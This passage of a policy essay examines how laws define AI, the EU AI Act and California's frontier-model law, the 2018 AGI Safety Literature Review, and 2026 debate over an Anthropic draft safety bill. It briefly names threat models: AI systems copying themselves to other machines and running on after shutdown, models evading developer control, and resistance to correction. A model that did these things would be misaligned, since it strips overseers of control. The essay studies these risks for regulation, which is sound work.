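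Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, doubt that a right definition exists. They warn that California defined "bot" so broadly that a person carrying a smartphone might count as one, and that American vehicle safety standards assume a human driver, which could keep automated vehicles off the road even if they prove to be the safest drivers. They advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns". For the tractor, this might mean a rule that no unattended vehicle may lower a drill outside the boundary of its job. The rule would apply whether the vehicle runs on a neural network or a clockwork timer.

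This approach has limits, because lawmakers have to know which behaviour to prohibit, and some rules apply to AI itself. A law that requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine has to specify which machines it covers. But even Lea's example of truthful advertising may not need a statutory definition of AI. If a company sells an ordinary kettle as an "AI kettle", a court can consider what buyers would take the label to mean and whether it misled them.

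### What governments have done

Weitzel surveyed legal definitions of AI by collecting one hundred AI policies from sixty-two countries and international bodies. He used news reports, tracking services, law firms' client notices and his own searches to find documents specifically about AI that a government or international body had adopted. He then sorted the words of each definition into themes by hand. He doesn't claim the collection is complete, and fifteen of the definitions come from the United States, so the percentages describe his collection more accurately than they describe legal definitions worldwide.

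Thirty-two of the hundred documents don't define AI. Autonomy or decision-making is the most common theme, appearing in 54 documents. Learning or adapting appears in 46, some kind of output in 42, and resemblance to human beings in 36. According to Weitzel, a quarter of the jurisdictions use definitions that would include a sundial.

Most of the 32 don't refute Lea's claim that laws can't operate without a definition. Many are declarations and strategies, such as the Bletchley Declaration from the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain. A declaration that AI should be safe imposes no duties, so nobody needs to know exactly what counts as AI.

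The binding laws on Weitzel's list are better evidence. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services impose duties on companies without defining AI, because they define something narrower, technology that generates content such as text, images and video. The product liability rules in Europe and Australia likewise cover software whether or not it is intelligent. A law does have to identify what its duties apply to, as Lea argues, but he is wrong that this has to be "AI".

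The European Union defined AI in Article 3(1) of the AI Act, adopted in 2024. The definition covers a "machine-based system" that operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The system may adapt after release but doesn't have to. It has objectives, as in Lea's definition, but doesn't have to be good at achieving them, so the definition covers the car that fails to detect pedestrians.

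The drawback of this definition is its breadth. Weitzel argues that it includes Microsoft Word and the game Minecraft. According to an explanatory passage in the Act, inference goes beyond "basic data processing", but he calls this incoherent because Alan Turing showed that a very simple machine, given enough time, can carry out any computation. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can tell a novel from a shopping list, since both consist of letters. A court can look at how a program works as a whole without asking whether its smallest steps are simple.

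In February 2025 the European Commission tried to draw this line in non-binding guidelines. They exclude basic data processing, simple statistical predictions and some traditional rule-based methods. One example of an excluded system is a chess program that searches through possible moves using fixed rules of thumb. On that reading, Deep Blue probably wasn't AI, though most people in 1997 would have said it was.

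The breadth of Article 3(1) also matters less than it seems, because most of the Act's heavier duties depend on what a system is for. A program that ranks job applicants is in a high-risk category and a spell-checker generally isn't. Schuett said that the term "AI" in the Commission's 2021 proposal was an "empty shell" and that the lists of techniques and uses determined what the rules covered. The final Act dropped the list of techniques but kept the list of uses.

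An Australian government discussion paper in 2023 described AI as an "engineered system", which Weitzel thinks could include almost anything people deliberately manufacture. But the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws instead of a general AI statute, so the wording of the definition matters much less.

### Rules for the most capable models

Lea's definition closely resembles the EU AI Act's description of general-purpose models, the kind that underlie chatbots. The Act identifies them by their generality and their ability "to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks". This wording is nearly the same as Legg and Hutter's, with "tasks" in place of "environments", and it has the same weakness, since it doesn't specify how wide the range must be.

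The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safeguards, if its training took more than 10^25 basic calculations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26. Neither law defines AGI. Schuett doubts that anyone could define it precisely enough, and suggests that lawmakers instead define more specific abilities, such as a system's ability to improve itself repeatedly, though his proposed definition of that ability would cover almost any program that learns.

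A count of calculations avoids the problems of the Legg-Hutter score. A company can estimate it before training starts, and it doesn't depend on a reference machine. But it measures how much computation went into training a model rather than what the model can do. Weitzel cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024 that beat several leading American models at mathematics and coding after a training run that cost about $5.5 million. By the usual estimate, the run took about 3.3 × 10^24 calculations, a third of the European threshold. He also notes that newer models gain much of their ability from extra computation after the user asks a question, which a limit on training doesn't count.

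The European Commission can change the threshold, and it can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its capabilities. To do that, it has to judge the model's performance on many different tasks, using benchmarks that someone has chosen and weighted.

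## The AGI Safety Literature Review and the regulation of AGI

Benchmarks protect the public only if competent people run them and someone with authority acts on the results. Lea had discussed this problem at the end of his August 2015 article, after liability.

### What Lea asked of regulators

Lea considered safety standards and a certification process "absolutely essential". Because few people outside AI research understood the subject, he wanted legislatures and governments to appoint expert advisory committees as soon as possible. He also thought countries might recognise one another's standards and certificates, and that any national system should leave room for future treaties. These measures had to protect the public without stifling innovation or creating needless paperwork.

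Mutual recognition means that a product certified in one country can be sold in another without further tests. Australia and the European Union have had such an agreement since 1999 for machinery, medical devices and some other goods. Lea connects mutual recognition with how much AI a country makes and how much it imports, which matters a lot for Australia. If Australia insists on its own certificate for an imported robot, the manufacturer may decide that a country of about 27 million people is too small a market to justify the extra work. Accepting a foreign certificate would give Australians access to the robot but leave them dependent on somebody else's tests. Lea doesn't say which he would choose.

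He does want governments to start early, partly because of Danaher's point about existential risk. The usual objection comes from David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, regulators can still change it but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is expensive. For example, a detailed standard for household robots written in 2015 would probably have contained nothing useful about robots that take spoken instructions through a language model.

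This objection mostly doesn't apply to an advisory committee, which can study the subject for years before anyone has to write a rule. So the committee, Lea's least ambitious request, was the one governments could most sensibly have granted at once.

### The 2018 review

Everitt and colleagues wrote their survey for people entering AGI safety research and for AI researchers who knew little about it. They give two reasons to study AGI before it exists. The first is precaution, just as a city may require earthquake-safe buildings even if an earthquake is fairly unlikely. The second is that controlling a machine more intelligent than its makers is an interesting problem in itself.

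They compared the research agendas of several groups, including OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and found seven recurring clusters of problems:

- **Value specification:** giving the system the right goals.
- **Reliability:** making sure it keeps pursuing those goals, even if it can modify itself.
- **Corrigibility:** getting it to cooperate when people try to correct or switch it off.
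- **Security:** protecting it from adversaries.
- **Safe learning:** preventing fatal mistakes while it is still learning.
- **Intelligibility:** building systems whose decisions people can understand.
- **Societal consequences:** dealing with legal, economic, political and military effects.

Only the agenda from the non-profit Future of Life Institute was broad enough to cover the last cluster, which includes everything Lea wrote about in 2015.

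Everitt and colleagues cite three surveys on when AGI will arrive. The first asked 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI, and their median estimate was 2045. The second covered several groups of researchers, whose medians fell between 2040 and 2050. The third, by Katja Grace and colleagues, asked 352 machine learning researchers when AI would do every task better than human workers, and the median was 2061. The shorter conference version of the review merges these results into "between 2040 and 2061", which hides the differences between the questions.

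Those differences affect forecasts. Mahler (2022) reports in a note to the law chapter *Regulating Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* that Grace's respondents expected AI to outperform humans at all tasks in 45 years but to automate all human jobs in 120, although the two events sound almost the same. When Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, the median forecast for the first event was 2047. That forecast is now three years old, and people can reasonably disagree about whether some existing models already meet the 2018 definition.

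### Public policy in the review

Lea probably wrote most of the section on public policy. He was the only lawyer among the three authors, and the section deals with standards bodies, consultations and legislative proposals, as his 2015 article did. Parts of it are also full of policy abbreviations, such as PPAI for "public policy on AI", that appear nowhere else in the paper. This is only an inference from his expertise and the style. The section mentions liability just once, in half a sentence about a European consultation, which is a little odd given that liability took up most of Lea's August article.

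The section starts with a disagreement about whether to regulate AI at all. Everitt and colleagues cite Olivia Erdélyi, a legal scholar, and Judy Goldsmith, a computer scientist, as calling for a global regulatory body, which somewhat overstates their 2018 proposal. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 version of the same paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe the original idea as an intergovernmental organisation that would host discussions and help set standards. Such a body couldn't order a company to withdraw a product. By 2020 they were calling it a regulatory agency, but they also thought an existing organisation might fill that role.

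The AGI Safety Literature Review argues for international action because AI's effects cross borders and a legislature has little power outside its own country. If two countries set incompatible rules for the same model, its developer has to satisfy both or leave one of the countries, and neither country can do much about harm that starts in a third. This argument supports Lea's remark about treaties and is more developed than anything in his own article.

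Others fear that regulation will reduce the benefits of AI. Everitt and colleagues cite Nota (2015), *AGI Risk and Friendly AI Policy Solutions*, among others, for this worry, and report that Nota would prefer more public money for safety research. Companies might learn from that research how to build safer systems, but they would still have to choose to build them.

*On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (Baum, 2017) is about how to influence that choice. Baum, who researches catastrophic risk, distinguishes extrinsic measures, such as laws and taxes, from intrinsic ones, which make AI researchers want to build safe systems. Everitt and colleagues describe him as wary of regulation because researchers may look for ways around it.

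Baum's own, milder summary is that some outside rules backfire and others work with almost no enforcement. A ban on burning the American flag might lead to more flag burning, because it would turn the act into a protest against the ban. Laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs generally succeed, although the authorities rarely enforce them. For AI, this means that lawmakers should find out how researchers will react to a rule before adopting it, but it isn't much of an argument against having rules.

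Everitt and colleagues list several of Baum's intrinsic measures. Researchers who care about safety can hold conferences and build a social norm around it. Customers such as carmakers and the military want AI that works safely, which gives researchers who want their funding a reason to work on safety. People can stop describing AGI as a race with a winner, since a careless race would likely produce an unsafe machine. Baum also suggests getting researchers to say publicly that they care about safety and reminding them when they act otherwise, because the discomfort may lead them to start caring about it.

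I think these ideas are good but depend too much on the researchers having the final say. An engineer may want another month of testing and still lose the argument to a manager who has promised customers a release date. A legal requirement to test would help the engineer win.

The section also includes a finding by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman that, in a mathematical model of a race to AGI, sharing information between teams can increase the danger. For example, a team that learns it is one month behind its rival knows that skipping a month of safety tests would let it catch up. Without that information, it couldn't tell whether skipping the tests would gain it anything. The model is simplified, but the result suggests that companies should disclose their safety problems to a regulator without necessarily disclosing their progress to one another.

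Everitt and colleagues then turn to private regulation. The engineers' association IEEE was writing guidelines on ethical design, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC had set up a committee on AI, and companies had formed the Partnership on AI to develop common recommendations. The section sensibly treats all of these as a kind of regulation, since an industry standard can determine the outcome of a case like that of Lea's tractor even if no parliament has voted on it.

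The AGI Safety Literature Review states that one could say public policy on AGI "does not exist". Governments did have policies on AI in general, which usually consisted of research funding and an early look at ethical and legal questions, with detailed rules to follow later. The European Union and its industry partners had committed more than 3 billion euros. South Korea and Japan had started large investment programmes after the program AlphaGo's victory at the board game Go, and Japan was trying out experimental rules in parts of its economy. Britain was setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. In the United States, the Obama administration had begun work on a federal policy, which the Trump administration dropped to concentrate on military AI and cybersecurity.

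This account was slightly out of date when it appeared. The longer version, from 22 May 2018, describes the European Commission's general policy framework as still missing and due no earlier than April, but the Commission had already published its strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, on 25 April. It is also surprising that three authors at an Australian university left out Australia.

The section ends with the danger of an arms race. In September 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the leader in AI would become the leader of the world. China had announced in July that it aimed to lead the field by 2030, and it was competing with the United States for researchers. Everitt and colleagues see this rhetoric as contrary to expert advice, and conclude that the professional bodies, companies and research institutes they have described will have to work hard to moderate it. They don't explain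 how an engineers' association could restrain China or the United States.

### The paper as a survey

Everitt and colleagues don't say how they searched for the works they cite or why they left others out, so a reader can't tell whether they judged a missing paper poor or irrelevant, or didn't know about it.

By contrast, McLean, Read and colleagues (2021), in *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence*, followed a published protocol for systematic reviews. They searched three databases on 26 August 2020 and found 136 articles, or 97 after removing duplicates. Eleven of these met their fixed criteria, and they found five more in the bibliographies of those eleven. Half of the final 16 were philosophical discussions.

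Anyone can repeat that search, but it misses most of the field. McLean and colleagues left out books, conference papers, reviews, preprints and work that was only about algorithms or engineering. Those rules exclude Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, OpenAI's and DeepMind's lists of safety problems, and the 2018 review itself. AGI safety researchers published mainly in those excluded formats, so the informal survey was much more useful for a newcomer in 2018.

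The AGI Safety Literature Review does need checking against its sources, though. Everitt and colleagues describe the second forecasting survey as covering 550 people, but roughly that many received the questionnaire and only 170 answered. One reader in an online discussion a couple of years later thought the paper covered a lot of ground but didn't find its organisation satisfying. The headings are clear enough, since most of the design ideas follow the seven clusters. But Everitt and colleagues summarise far more than they judge, so a newcomer gets little sense of which problems matter most or which solutions are likely to fail.

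Mahler, a lawyer, cites the "AGI Safety Literature Review" for the meaning of AGI and for its overview of safety problems, the parts Lea is least likely to have written.

### AGI policy by 2026

The claim that AGI policy doesn't exist stayed roughly true for some years. Mahler notes that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act directly regulated only certain kinds of narrow AI, and he thinks existing systems should be the priority.

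By contrast, since August 2025 the final Act has required developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), reduce any risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. An explanatory passage in the Act lists models that copy themselves among the possible dangers. The 2018 paper's "less obvious" problems include nearly the same danger, that an AGI could run copies of itself on other machines and that these might keep running after someone switched off the original.

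Whether the 2018 claim is still true depends on how one reads it. The European and Californian laws on advanced models do not use the term "AGI", but both now address some of the dangers that Everitt and colleagues had in mind, which seems more important.

Lea's requests have had mixed results. Companies can now be certified under the 2023 standard ISO/IEC 42001, but it covers how an organisation manages its AI, not whether a particular system is safe. A ladder manufacturer could keep excellent complaint records and still sell a ladder with a bad weld. European rules also don't require the developer of a general-purpose model to get an outside body's approval before releasing it. Countries therefore have no certificates for the models themselves that they could mutually recognise.

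Governments have done better on expert advice, though slowly. Britain founded an AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, and the United States soon followed. Australia announced its own in November 2025, ten years after Lea's article, with about A$30 million and a planned start in early 2026. These institutes give governments staff who can examine a model themselves, which is better than the committees Lea asked for. But being able to test a model doesn't give an institute the power to stop its release, and Britain set up its institute without any legal power to demand access.

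In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. The bill is closer to what Lea meant by certification. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine AI companies and their models. If they found an imminent risk of a listed kind, they would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. The companies could pay the evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

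Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the evaluators would not need a licence. A firm registers by putting its name on a list, whereas to get a licence it normally has to show that it is competent, and the authority can revoke the licence. Lea wanted a formal finding from an authorised body, so he would presumably have preferred licences.

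But a licence wouldn't solve the problem of who chooses the evaluator. Suppose one firm reports serious risks in four out of ten models and another in one out of ten. Neither firm's fee depends on its findings. A company that wants a clean report will still hire the second firm, and the first will notice it is losing customers.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for this with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Some factories could no longer choose their auditors. Instead, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. AI evaluation is harder than measuring smoke, because two honest evaluators may disagree about what a test shows. Random assignment still looks more valuable than a licence,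 though a law could require both.

The draft's test for blocking a model is also a problem. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Lea worried that unforeseeable behaviour would let companies escape liability after an accident. In the draft, requiring foreseeability would limit what a regulator can do before an accident, when much less is known. If a model could help somebody make a biological weapon but nobody had yet tried, the company's lawyers would argue that the danger wasn't imminent.

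Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which is already before Congress, and says the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. He also holds Anthropic to its reputation for putting safety first, much as Baum suggests reminding people of their public statements. This had some effect, since Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording that would override state laws.

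In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. The criticism of the draft may have had little influence on his proposals, because he had already called for a slowdown in September.

Amodei also suggests that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to help build the next one. This proposal concerns AGI in nearly the 2018 paper's sense, since the paper describes how a system that improves its successors could set off an "intelligence explosion". A compulsory wait would also weaken the incentive in Armstrong's model, because a company couldn't overtake its rivals by skipping it. But developers beyond the reach of an American law could use the wait to catch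 up.
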